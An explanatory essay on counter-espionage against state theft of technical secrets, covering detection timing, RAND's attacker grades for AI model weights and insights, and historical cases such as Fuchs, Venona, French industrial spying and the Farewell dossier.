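# Defending Sensitive Technical Assets Against State Espionage Through Detection and Disruption

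## How counter-espionage works and what it protects

Counter-espionage is the work of finding, understanding and defeating another state's efforts to obtain secrets. Many of those secrets are technical. In the twentieth century foreign services sought bomb designs, aircraft and computers, and they now also seek the models and methods of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Most of this spying happens in peacetime, and allies spy on one another too. Locks and passwords keep out many intruders, but an intelligence service has skilled staff and a large budget and can keep trying for years, so some attempts will succeed. Counter-espionage therefore works by detecting intrusions that have already begun and trying to stop or spoil them before the intruder gains anything useful.

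### Security, policing and counter-espionage

Professionals use the term "counter-espionage" more narrowly than the public does. Wasemiller's *The Anatomy of Counterintelligence*, a 1969 article from the CIA's internal journal, divides counterintelligence into security and counter-espionage. Security sets up passive defences (fences, safes, passes, background checks) against any potential adversary. Counter-espionage targets a particular one. The service must identify that adversary, find out which operations it is running, and then penetrate and manipulate those operations until they work against their sponsor. Matschulat's *Coordination and Cooperation in Counterintelligence* makes the same distinction. Under this division, vetting and encryption count as security, however sophisticated they become, because they do the same job whether the adversary is an amateur or a foreign intelligence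 officer.

Official American definitions of counterintelligence have moved towards active measures. Poteat's *Counterintelligence, Homeland Security, and Domestic Intelligence* (2017) records that in 1981 Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence work, covered only activities "to protect against" espionage and excluded personnel, physical, document and communications security. The amended definition, given in TaoSecurity's *Defining Counterintelligence* (2018), adds "identify", "deceive", "exploit" and "disrupt" before "protect".

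Counter-espionage differs from police work mainly in whom it pursues and when it acts, though Wasemiller thinks the methods are much alike. A police officer has a duty to arrest a culprit as soon as possible, while a counterintelligence officer usually hides what he knows until he has learned all he can, and may keep hiding it to mislead the other side. He may also be watching someone who has not yet broken any law. Once the spy commits an offence, the service can call in the police, and from then on the case needs evidence that a court will accept.

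### Why states keep trying

The Hague Convention of 1907 has rules for spies in war, but there are almost none for peacetime spying. Terry (2020), in *The Riddle of the Sands*, finds no treaty or firm rule of customary international law that explicitly deals with it. Pereira and da Silva (2025), in *The Legality of International Espionage Based on the Nature of the Target*, note that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 prohibits some acts, but that convention governs diplomats and their hosts, not espionage in general.

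Most states punish spying under their own criminal law, but the spy can be hard to reach. An officer with diplomatic immunity goes home, and a hacker can work from an office in his own capital. The main American statute on industrial spying is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which Congress wrote at the start of the internet age. Ehrman (2024), a CIA counterintelligence analyst, judges in the retrospective *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?* that the act has been ineffective against cyber threats and does not seem to have done much to stop China's technology theft.

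The gains from theft can be very large. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, says in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief probably saves more than the training figures suggest, since they leave out talent and infrastructure.

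A failed attempt costs the attacker little by comparison. A state that already employs the hackers and owns the tools pays only the marginal cost of one more operation, which RAND puts much lower than the cost of developing the capability and mounting the attack from scratch. Repeated attempts can also make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If each operation had a 2 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

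Better diplomatic relations do not reliably reduce the number of attempts either. Writing in the late 1960s, Matschulat counted 5,943 Soviet officials in non-Communist countries and estimated that at least 60 per cent were intelligence personnel. He observed that their work did not slow down when US-Soviet relations improved.

### From a first sign to a response

Counter-espionage cases tend to follow the same steps. The defender notices a sign of espionage, identifies the actor and the target, assesses the loss, chooses a response and fixes the weakness the actor exploited. What the defender learns makes the next sign easier to notice.

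A sign of espionage may be technical, such as an unfamiliar address in a network log or a file pattern that links an event to a known intruder (an "indicator"). It may also come from a person. George Blake, an officer of the British Secret Intelligence Service, worked for Soviet intelligence for years until a Polish defector identified him. Matschulat reports an American calculation that Blake handed over 4,720 pages of documents between 1953 and his arrest in 1961. Matschulat argues that a service can learn whether it has a traitor only from a highly placed source inside the opposing service or from a defector. A defector is less useful because his former service knows he has left and can start repairing the damage.

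Identifying who is responsible matters because the same sign can mean different things. A stolen password that a criminal would use for fraud may be a foreign service's first step towards a particular laboratory. Ehrman sees counterintelligence as above all the study of how foreign services behave, and estimates that an officer needs one to five years in the job to gain a working knowledge of it. Someone who knows a service's habits has a better chance of guessing what it will want next from what it stole first.

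The defender then has to work out what the thief took, whether they can use it, and what else they could have reached with the same access. In Blake's case the loss included much more than documents, because he identified a highly placed Russian agent, whom the Soviets then killed.

The possible responses differ in who can carry them out and in how much they give away:

- Watching gives away nothing, so long as the intruder does not notice.
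- Deception feeds him false material through a channel that he trusts. The Double-Cross System, which Mark Reagan's glossary *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014) describes as a counter-espionage and deception operation of the Second World War, is the classic example.
- Exposure names the culprit in public.
- Expulsion sends home an officer whom immunity shields from trial. Arrest deals with one who has no such shield.
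- Closing the hole means changing the passwords, patching the software or removing the insider's access. It has to happen sooner or later whichever of the others the defender picks.

A company can do the first three and the last on its own systems. Only a government can expel or arrest spies, or continuously contest hostile cyber operations short of war, as the American doctrine of persistent engagement prescribes.

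### Acting or watching

It is hard to decide when to stop watching an intruder and act. Acting can end the loss, but it also reveals what the defender knows and sometimes how he learned it. An intruder who finds one of his addresses blocked can switch to others the defender has not found. Wasemiller makes a similar point about people. If a service rushes to expel a Soviet officer or arrest a single spy, unidentified successors resume the work, but if it studies the officer or spy patiently, it may eventually control them.

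Ehrman cites Ghost Stories as an example of patience rewarded. This American operation targeted Russian "illegals", intelligence officers who live abroad under false identities and without diplomatic cover. American officers ran a Russian source for years, acquired details of the illegals, and eventually got the source out of Russia. The operation lasted more than a decade and ended with arrests and a prisoner exchange. An arrest in the early years would have removed one or two illegals and might well have led Moscow to hunt for the source.

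Watching an intruder for longer is not always better. Wasemiller calls collecting counterintelligence for its own sake "a grave error", since all of it should serve as a basis for some counteraction. He also holds that nobody can decide what action to take, or when, until they have the last piece of pertinent information. That is hard to accept as practical advice, because a defender who is losing material every day cannot wait that long. A more usable rule is to keep watching only while what the defender would learn in another week is worth more than the material they would lose. Deception can make it worthwhile to watch for longer, because it makes some of what the intruder takes worthless or harmful to him.

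### The timing condition

Detection stops a theft only if it comes early enough. The condition is

time to detect + time to respond < time to complete,

where the first and last run from the intruder's entry and the response time runs from the moment of detection.

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, states a version of it as P > D + R, meaning that the time a protective device delays an attacker must exceed the time needed to detect the attack and react to it. His example is a jeweller's shop where the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds. Robbers who meet no resistance from the window have all that time to fill their bags, but if the glass holds for longer, the police arrive before they get in.

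Designers of secure buildings use the same arithmetic, but they start the clock when a sensor first detects the intruder. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, calls for enough barriers after that point to delay the intruder until the guards arrive. By this measure, a strong door that a burglar opens unnoticed gives the guards no extra time. Likewise, if a network's obstacles are all at its edge and its alarms are all behind them, the obstacles give the defenders no extra time to respond.

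The value of late detection depends on the asset. A spy can steal a design file or the weights of an AI model (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) by copying them once. Stealing other assets, such as a research programme, requires continuing access because future results do not exist yet. For these assets, the useful measure is what an article in Times Higher Education calls exposure time, or how long an intruder can work undisturbed.

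Suppose an intruder gains access to both kinds on day 0. Copying out the file takes two days. The research programme runs for 600 days and, for simplicity, produces equally valuable results each day.

| Defender removes the intruder on | File | Research programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | copy incomplete | 0.2% lost |
| Day 30 | all lost | 5% lost |
| Day 300 | all lost | 50% lost |
| Never | all lost | 100% lost |

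Cutting the delay from 300 days to 30 saves 45 per cent of the research but none of the file. To save the file, the defender has to detect and respond within two days. The straight-line assumption can overstate the value of the research saved, because a single early result may be the one that matters. Nobody can get a stolen copy back, but late detection still does some good. The owner learns that a rival has the file and can close the security gap before the next version exists, and a government can adjust its plans.

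RAND states that most advanced persistent threats, which are patient and well-resourced intruders such as state services, persist for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed added that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases are therefore a skewed sample, because they come from the thefts that somebody noticed and was willing to talk about.

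### What an AI company has to lose

An AI company holds three assets that a foreign state might want: the weights of its models, its training methods, and its unpublished research. The weights are the clearest example of a one-copy asset. RAND lists only two things a thief needs to use them: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The defender's main advantage is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect while it is happening.

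Training methods are the procedures for preparing data, training a model and refining it afterwards. Unpublished research is findings that the company has not released and may not have used yet. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat the two together as "algorithmic insights". They argue that stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while he can apply a stolen insight to every model he builds from then on, provided that he has the computing power, data and engineers to do so. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used the technique to improve each of its own language models.

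Insights also lose their value, some within weeks and others over years. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a stolen method that cuts computing needs to a third is worth about one year of ordinary progress.

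Unpublished research is mostly a continuing-access asset, because a thief whom the company removes today misses tomorrow's results. Training methods fall between the two kinds. Companies revise them with each generation of models, so even late detection can protect the newer versions. Yet a single method can be small enough to leak in one conversation, which network monitoring would not detect. Workshop participants consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

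### Five grades of attacker

How much warning a defender gets depends heavily on who is trying. RAND sorts attacking operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time and money:

- OC1 covers amateur attempts, roughly one person with limited professional expertise who spends several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 covers professional opportunists, roughly one capable hacker with his own tools, several weeks and up to $10,000.
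- OC3 covers criminal syndicates of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money and skill but already have access.
- OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, with about 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications.
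- OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people whose expertise runs years ahead of public knowledge, several years of work and up to $1 billion.

RAND pairs each grade with a security level, SL1 to SL5, and claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. The grades apply to operations rather than countries, since one state can operate at several grades. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. These states can also run lower-grade operations by recruiting an employee who already has access.

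## Espionage by allies: the atomic bomb project and French collection against American companies

The Soviet Union stole the design of the atomic bomb while it was a wartime ally of the United States and Britain, and the alliance made the theft easier. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), an official volume on the codebreaking that later exposed the spies, cites the alliance as the main reason Soviet intelligence found America easier to work in than the German and Japanese services did. An ally could post large numbers of officials in the United States, and many Americans regarded the Russians as comrades who deserved help.

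The alliance also weakened the American response. In May 1941 the FBI arrested Gaik Ovakimian, the senior representative in the United States of the Soviet security service later known as the KGB. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next month, and the State Department soon let him go home. The FBI followed his successor from April 1943 until he left in 1944 and catalogued hundreds of contacts and leads. But the raids and prosecutions had stopped. When American intelligence officers bought Soviet cipher documents from Finnish émigrés in late 1944, the White House ordered them to return the papers to the Soviet embassy.

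### Fuchs, Hall and a clearance taken on trust

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, MI5's account of the case, he joined Britain's atomic weapons programme in 1941 and offered its secrets to Moscow late that year through a fellow exile. In 1943 he went to the United States with a British team to work on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

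American officials did not vet Fuchs. The FBI's file on the case records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared the whole team. The FBI had agreed in April 1943 to leave everyone connected with the bomb to the Army unless military intelligence requested its help, and the project never asked the FBI to investigate anyone on the team. In 1944 the project told the FBI that Fuchs was moving to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and nobody checked him further.

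The procedure stayed the same after the war. In October 1947 a British official in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, to clear Fuchs for another visit, and the commission did so by letter 16 days later. Its general manager explained in 1950 that the United States accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones. The security of each country's secrets therefore depended on the others' vetting. When Fuchs joined the British atomic research centre at Harwell after the war, MI5 reviewed pre-war allegations of communist activity against him and found nothing it considered incriminating.

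Fuchs said in his confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, that he had at first intended only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was going on, but he ended up giving them far more. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium that a bomb needs. At Los Alamos, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he became a source on the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core, and on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. He handed his material to Harry Gold, an American courier he knew only as "Raymond". MI5 believes this information, combined with reports from other sources, helped the Soviet Union progress rapidly on what was in effect a copy of the American design.

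Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, was one of those other sources. An article in The Nation describes how he travelled to New York in October 1944, on the pretext of spending his 19th birthday with his family, and how he and his friend Saville Sax each sought out and found a Soviet agent. The agents doubted Hall until he showed them convincing information about the project. Sax then became his courier. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes a Soviet report in which Hall offers regular news of the experiments, because he thought everyone already knew the principle of the bomb and progress in the practical work mattered more. The same site suggests that his first Los Alamos secrets reached the Soviets before Fuchs's did. The site is a weaker source than the official accounts, but if it is right, Soviet scientists could soon check one spy's figures against another's.

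### How Venona found them

Soviet officers in the United States sent their important messages home by commercial telegraph, and the US Army collected copies. To encrypt a message, a clerk first replaced words and phrases with four-digit numbers from a codebook. He then added random digits from a "one-time pad", a booklet shared only with the recipient, adding each digit separately without carrying. The system is secure as long as nobody uses the same page twice. But in early 1942, for reasons still unknown, the KGB's printers duplicated more than 35,000 pages and bound the duplicates into different pads.

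A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose two clerks use the same page, which begins with 7365. One has the code number 4821 and sends 1186. The other has 3050 and sends 0315. An analyst who subtracts one message from the other, again digit by digit, removes the random digits altogether:

1186 − 0315 = 1871 = 4821 − 3050

If the analyst guesses the first code number correctly, the second follows. When both messages then make sense, the guess was probably right.

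The Army began studying the telegrams in February 1943, and the analyst Richard Hallock found signs of the duplicate pages that autumn. Removing the random digits left text that was still in code, so the linguist Meredith Gardner rebuilt the KGB's codebook without having seen a copy. Late in 1946 he worked out how the clerks spelled English names, and he soon read a 1944 message that listed prominent atomic scientists. The programme, later called Venona, eventually decrypted about 2,900 telegrams at least in part.

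Soviet officers used cover names, so reading a message was not enough to identify the spy. From 1948, Robert Lamphere of the FBI worked with Gardner to match these names to real people, using details of their jobs, travel and families. One cover name, REST, belonged to a scientist who had given the Soviets a technical paper in 1944. On 29 August 1949, the day the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission sent the FBI that paper, and its author was K. Fuchs.

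Nearly eight years had passed since Fuchs first approached the Soviets, so detection came far too late to protect the bomb design. By September 1949 the FBI could also tell the British that Fuchs's name appeared in the notebook of Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician, and in a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents. His brother-in-law in Massachusetts had been a Communist Party member. A proper American background check in 1943 might have found this, though nobody can know whether Groves would then have sent a badly needed physicist home.

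### Why a court convicted Fuchs and never tried Hall

Investigators could use the decrypted messages only to start an investigation. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, explains that the Army, which could not legally do police work, gave the messages to the FBI on condition that the FBI never reveal the codebreaking or use them as evidence. MI5 therefore opened Fuchs's letters and listened to his telephone calls, but found nothing incriminating.

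MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator Jim Skardon had a pretext for talking to Fuchs because Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany. Skardon gained Fuchs's confidence over several months, and in December 1949 told him that MI5 knew about the spying. Fuchs denied it, then confessed in January and later pleaded guilty. His lawyer argued that the first three offences could not have harmed the state because Russia was Britain's ally at the time, according to a BBC account reprinted in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. On 1 March 1950 Fuchs still received 14 years, the maximum for the charges.

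When members of Parliament asked why the Americans had detected the leak and the British had not, Prime Minister Clement Attlee refused to discuss sources of intelligence (Hansard, 1950). He was protecting an American secret, and his own security service took the blame in public.

Gardner's team had found Hall too, in a 1944 message about his recruitment. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess. The usual explanation, given in the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, is that the government did not prosecute him because it had too little evidence apart from the decrypts, which it considered too valuable to reveal in open court. Pruitt, writing for the History website, agrees, but Benson and Warner say only that this was "probably" the reason. Pruitt adds that Hall later moved to Britain and had a distinguished career in biological research.

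Their caution is sensible, because the decrypts might have failed as evidence anyway. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* publishes parts of a 1956 memorandum in which Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, considered using Venona in trials. He wanted to hide the extent of the codebreaking from Moscow, but he also expected defence lawyers to object that the messages were hearsay. He thought that gaps in the text, uncertain translation and changing cover names made positive identification extremely difficult. The FBI had once matched the cover name ANTENNA to Joseph Weichbrod, who was about the right age, had a communist background, had attended the right college, had worked at the right Army base and had a wife called Ethel. ANTENNA was in fact Julius Rosenberg, whose wife was also called Ethel. The codebreakers had similar worries. The US Department of Defense's *Venona*, an internal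 study, warns that a name in the traffic does not prove that the person worked secretly for the Russians.

By 1951, keeping Venona secret also protected much less than the Americans supposed. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, had joined the Army's Russian codebreaking section in 1945. Kim Philby, the British intelligence liaison officer in Washington and another Soviet agent, received the translations regularly from autumn 1949. Moscow therefore knew a good deal about Venona when the FBI questioned Hall. A trial would still have revealed to the Soviets which messages the Americans had read and how they had interpreted them, and to the public that the programme existed.

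The two men's cases differed because Fuchs confessed. The ban on using the decrypts applied to both, and MI5 would probably have had no case against Fuchs if he had kept denying everything. Venona also exposed Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst. To get evidence it could use against her, the FBI routed bait documents through her office and arrested her with them in her handbag. Appeal courts overturned both of her convictions.

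### The delay between London and Washington

Fuchs's confession was most useful for finding his American contacts, but Britain and the United States quarrelled over access to him. The FBI sent an agent to London as soon as it heard of the arrest on 2 February 1950. MI5's head, Percy Sillitoe, told the agent that British law forbade outsiders to interview a prisoner awaiting trial unless the prisoner asked. After the trial the Home Office raised further objections, including the time allowed for an appeal and the debates in Parliament. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for the rest of the network. Sillitoe replied that he had passed on every lead in the confession, and that a new interrogator might have destroyed the trust Skardon was rebuilding with Fuchs. British officials told the FBI's agent privately that their government feared more publicity because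 the FBI's part in identifying Fuchs had already embarrassed MI5.

FBI agents first met Fuchs on 20 May, 107 days after his arrest, and he identified Gold from photographs. Gold's arrest on 22 May quickly led to David Greenglass, a soldier who had worked at Los Alamos, and in June Greenglass implicated his brother-in-law, Rosenberg. But Philby had learned by late September 1949 that the British and Americans suspected Fuchs, and in October Moscow began warning the American agents who had dealt with him.

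### What compartmentation did and did not prevent

Groves's main protection against leaks was compartmentation, giving each worker only the information his job required. It worked best between sites. Most people at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know what they were making. Los Alamos was more open because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, believed that physicists could not design a bomb without talking to other groups, and he held regular meetings for them to do so. British scientists ran some of the work there. The Los Alamos National Laboratory lists Otto Frisch as leader of the Critical Assemblies group and Egon Bretscher as leader of Super Experiments, which concerned the hydrogen bomb.

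Stricter rules would probably have reduced what Hall and Greenglass could learn, but they would have limited Fuchs much less. He developed designs and equations for the bomb, so he needed to know the secrets he was giving away. He also brought his knowledge of gaseous diffusion with him when the project moved him from New York to Los Alamos. Spies in different compartments can also supply information that, when combined, reveals more than any one of them knows. Benson and Warner count at least four Soviet agents at Los Alamos alone.

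Compartmentation helps more after a leak, because limiting access also limits the number of suspects. MI5 says investigators narrowed the search for REST to two German-born physicists, Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls.

The same secrecy also kept information from the people who were supposed to catch spies. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, reportedly knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until spring 1943, when a Communist Party official under FBI surveillance inadvertently revealed it. In early 1949 a joint centre set up by the CIA, Army and Navy to follow counterintelligence leads asked for more of Gardner's reports, but the Army apparently sent none. Philby was reading the translations by the end of that year. Compartmentation depends on admitting the right people, and vetting had failed to ensure that.

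### France and American companies

Unlike the Soviet Union, which became an adversary within a few years of the war, France remained an ally while its intelligence service collected against American companies. Pierre Marion, who headed the French foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later said on American television that he had set up a branch to obtain commercial and technological secrets, including those of American firms. He thought it would be wrong to spy on the United States politically because it was an ally, but he regarded the two countries as competitors in technology and trade.

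French and American press reports said that French intelligence had placed or recruited people in the European offices of IBM, the chipmaker Texas Instruments, and Corning, which made glass and optical fibre. The stolen material reportedly went to Groupe Bull, France's state-owned computer maker, which was losing money.

*Economic Espionage* (Cooper, 1996) partly confirms this. It is a written statement to the Senate by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and it covers espionage by five American allies without naming them. Cooper reported that in the late 1980s the intelligence agency of "Country B" recruited agents at the European offices of three US computer and electronics firms, apparently to steal unusually sensitive technical information for a struggling company in that country. That company owned an American firm with classified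 Pentagon contracts, so it also had a lawful way into American defence work.

The Federation of American Scientists added a note to its copy of GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996) identifying Country B as France and Countries A, C and D as Israel, Germany and Japan, but labelled this as rumour. The description fits the press reports well, except that Corning is not an obvious example of a computer or electronics firm. GAO had already named France, alongside the Soviet Union and Israel, in its 1992 testimony *Economic Espionage*, and said that espionage against American technology had saved the three countries billions of dollars and many years of research.

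Cooper's five countries differed in who did the collecting and what became of the results:

| Country | Who collected | Purpose or result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | State intelligence, the most aggressive of any ally | Helped its arms industry; sold or traded information to other countries |
| B | State intelligence, since the 1960s | Made its weapons cheaper to develop and easier to export |
| C | Companies with some help from state intelligence | Same aims as B, pursued less actively |
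| D | Private companies | The companies used it themselves, and the government obtained much of it |
| E | No sign of state espionage against the United States | Technology leaked onwards to countries barred from buying it |

Country B's motive was economic. It wanted to make its own weapons, but its armed forces bought too few to keep the factories in business, so it had to export. Stolen technology cut the cost of research and made the exports more attractive. Better relations with Moscow did not weaken that motive, and Cooper says they allowed Country B's services to move resources to economic targets.

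In the early 1990s American newspapers obtained a document, attributed to the French intelligence service, that listed American companies and the information wanted from each. Hughes Aircraft, one of the companies listed, withdrew from the Paris Air Show. Such a list is evidence of what a service wants, though not of theft, and a company named on one can use it to protect the right projects.

### Spying in both directions

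France also caught American officers. In the mid-1990s, its government asked several Americans to leave, including the CIA's station chief in Paris, and accused them of paying French officials for information, some of it about trade negotiations. Allies normally settle these cases in private, but this request reached the newspapers. American officials suspected that the approaching French presidential election was part of the reason.

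Some two decades later, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that revealed British and American operations against allies. One target was Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, which served the European Union's institutions in Brussels. Belgacom found and removed sophisticated malicious software on its systems, but only the leaked documents connected the intrusion to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ had redirected Belgacom engineers to fake web pages that infected their computers. A Belgian criminal investigation never brought anyone to trial.

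The same leaks led to reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, one of several reported US operations in allied networks. Germany asked for an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other. The talks failed, and President Barack Obama said publicly that the United States had no such agreement with any country. Such a promise would have been hard to verify, and other allies would have asked for the same. German prosecutors opened an inquiry into the phone tapping but later dropped it for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. They had more success with an employee of Germany's foreign intelligence service who had sold documents to the CIA. After his arrest, the government asked the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave.

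Germany's position was awkward because its foreign intelligence service cooperated closely with the NSA and later turned out to have spied on European partners. Germany and the United States kept sharing intelligence about terrorism throughout the dispute.

### Disrupting a friend's operation

A government that catches an ally spying usually wants to stop the spying and keep the alliance, so it cannot use many of the measures it might use against an adversary. It can complain privately and ask an intelligence officer to leave without announcing an expulsion. The targeted company can dismiss the employee who was passing documents, as the American firms in the French case reportedly did. These measures end one operation but do the ally little harm, so they probably do not deter the next one.

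Another solution is to write rules that apply to every country. According to the lawyer James Pooley, whose account RFE/RL reports, the FBI found that many countries, including several American allies, had official programmes to steal trade secrets. Congress considered several bills in response in 1996, and one became the Economic Espionage Act, which covers theft for any foreign government. Prosecutors can use such a law against an ally's agent without the government declaring the ally an enemy. Cooper's use of letters instead of country names similarly let companies learn how allies collected information without the Senate accusing any of them by name. The drawback is that a firm planning to open an office abroad could not tell from the letters whether its host country was one of them.

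In response to the Fuchs case, the FBI suggested to the Attorney General in March 1950 that an ally clearing one of its own scientists for American atomic work should send a written report of its investigation, and that the scientist should fill in a questionnaire for the FBI to see. This would have let Americans question a clearance without repeating the whole investigation.

Allies can cut cooperation in the area that leaked and continue it elsewhere. *What's the Context?* (2020), from the British government's history blog, describes how the Fuchs case shook atomic cooperation with the United States while the wider alliance held. Cooperation on codebreaking also continued. Gardner's British colleagues had learned of his breakthrough before the FBI did, and Benson and Warner describe cooperation on Venona from 1948 as complete and profitable. That cooperation helped expose Donald Maclean,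 a British diplomat who spied for Moscow. It also gave Philby access to Venona, and Maclean escaped to the Soviet Union in 1951 before anyone could arrest him.

### Is allied spying harmless?

Some people treat spying between allies as a normal part of diplomacy that does little damage. This view has some merit. According to Cooper, Country B did not seek war plans or similar defence information. An ally with better weapons may even strengthen the common defence. The evidence of harm is also weaker than it first appears. Cooper gives eight examples for Country A, the most aggressive of the five, but states as fact in only two that someone stole or paid for secrets. The others describe suspicions, allegations or attempts to target a technology.

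Stolen technology does not always stay with the ally that took it. Country A sold or traded what it collected to build political alliances and find other sources of arms. In Country E, a small government staff responsible for industrial security often lost its arguments with business, and technology reached countries to which the United States would not have sold it. An alliance can also end while the secret is still valuable. Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union when it was a wartime partner, and within five years it was America's main adversary and had the bomb. Commercial theft also does direct damage, since a company that loses a contract to a rival using its own designs is harmed even if the rival is from an allied country such as France.

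Defenders of allied spying say it can serve a legitimate purpose. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, argued in a newspaper article that the United States spied on European companies because they paid bribes to win contracts. He said the United States reported the bribes to the government awarding the contract and did not pass secrets to American firms. This is a reasonable defence of collecting information about bribery, but it would not justify stealing a competitor's designs. Outsiders cannot easily check which an agency has done, because the same intercepted messages may contain both evidence of bribery and designs.

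Checking on a partner is easier to defend. The United States had good reason to find out whether Country E was losing American technology, and it would have gained a great deal by examining Britain's clearance of Fuchs. In both cases it could have started by asking. Fuchs's excuse was that he believed the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb. Dick White, who later headed MI5, thought his motives "relatively speaking pure", because Fuchs was angry that Britain and America were withholding vital information from an ally. But Fuchs kept spying for years after the war against Germany ended.

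## The Farewell dossier: expulsions and doctored technology against Soviet collectors, 1981 to 1985

In July 1981, at an economic summit in Ottawa, President François Mitterrand of France told President Ronald Reagan that French counter-espionage had a source inside the KGB. France offered to share the source's material with the Americans, even though it was spying on American companies at the time. The source was Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Moscow who assessed the Western technology that Soviet spies brought home. Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, later wrote in the CIA's journal that Vetrov had photographed about 4,000 KGB documents (*Duping the Soviets*, 1996).

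Vetrov had French contacts from an earlier posting to Paris. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) describes how a man named Prévost, who had links to the French domestic security service (DST), helped Vetrov hide an incident there from Soviet officials. When he offered his services, the DST gave him the code name "Farewell". Xavier Ameil, an engineer with the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, met him five times in 1981 before someone from the French embassy took over.

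Starting in 1982, the United States used the dossier to feed Soviet collectors faulty technology. In 1983, France and other countries began using it to expel the collectors.

### A shopping list for spies

Soviet industry ordered the technology it wanted stolen, using a procedure described in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Engineers in 12 industrial ministries requested Western documents or machines. The Military-Industrial Commission, whose members ran the main arms ministries, turned the requests into a list of "requirements". Each entry gave the item, its priority, the ministry that wanted it and the most a collector could spend. Some entries also named the Western firm or person that had the item. The commission assigned each entry to one or more collectors. The ministries evaluated what they received,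 and the commission reported each year how much money the programme had saved.

One entry from the early 1980s was a request for a particular American machine for testing memory chips. The KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade were both assigned to obtain it. Soviet engineers copied the design of the machine that arrived, saving several hundred man-years of work. The commission set aside more than 1.25 million roubles (over $3.5 million) for an American Mark 46 torpedo, and about half a billion roubles a year in total.

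The KGB's part of the list went to its Directorate T, which had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad, in groups called Line X. Most were trained scientists who posed as science attachés, trade officials, or engineers inspecting goods a Western company was making for the Soviet Union. Military intelligence (the GRU), the East European services and the Soviet Academy of Sciences also worked from the same list.

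Détente, the easing of relations with the West in the 1970s, gave Line X many openings. From 1972, joint commissions on subjects such as farming and computers brought Soviet delegations to American firms. Weiss recalls that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The leading scientists and managers of the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. The request was legal and left the Pentagon no time to object.

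### Why ordinary security had missed it

In the 1970s the United States relied heavily on export controls to protect its technology. In 1974 President Richard Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries, as a study run by Weiss had advised. The ban gave the KGB more reason to steal what Soviet industry could no longer buy, but American intelligence was not looking for theft. According to Weiss, it had no standing instruction to collect information on the subject and few sources, if any. When he and a few colleagues argued that Moscow had a master plan, officials answered that there was no evidence of one.

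Officials occasionally caught a single attempt. The Commerce Department discovered that Line X had set up a dummy company to buy an embargoed computer, and officials intercepted the container and filled it with sandbags. This kept one computer from the Soviets but did not show how many others had got through.

Vetrov's documents set out Directorate T's goals, successes and unmet requirements. They also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. The Soviet government had created Directorate T in 1970, so 11 years passed before the West had documentary proof of what it was doing. The proof came from a source inside the opposing service, which is where Matschulat had said a defender must look.

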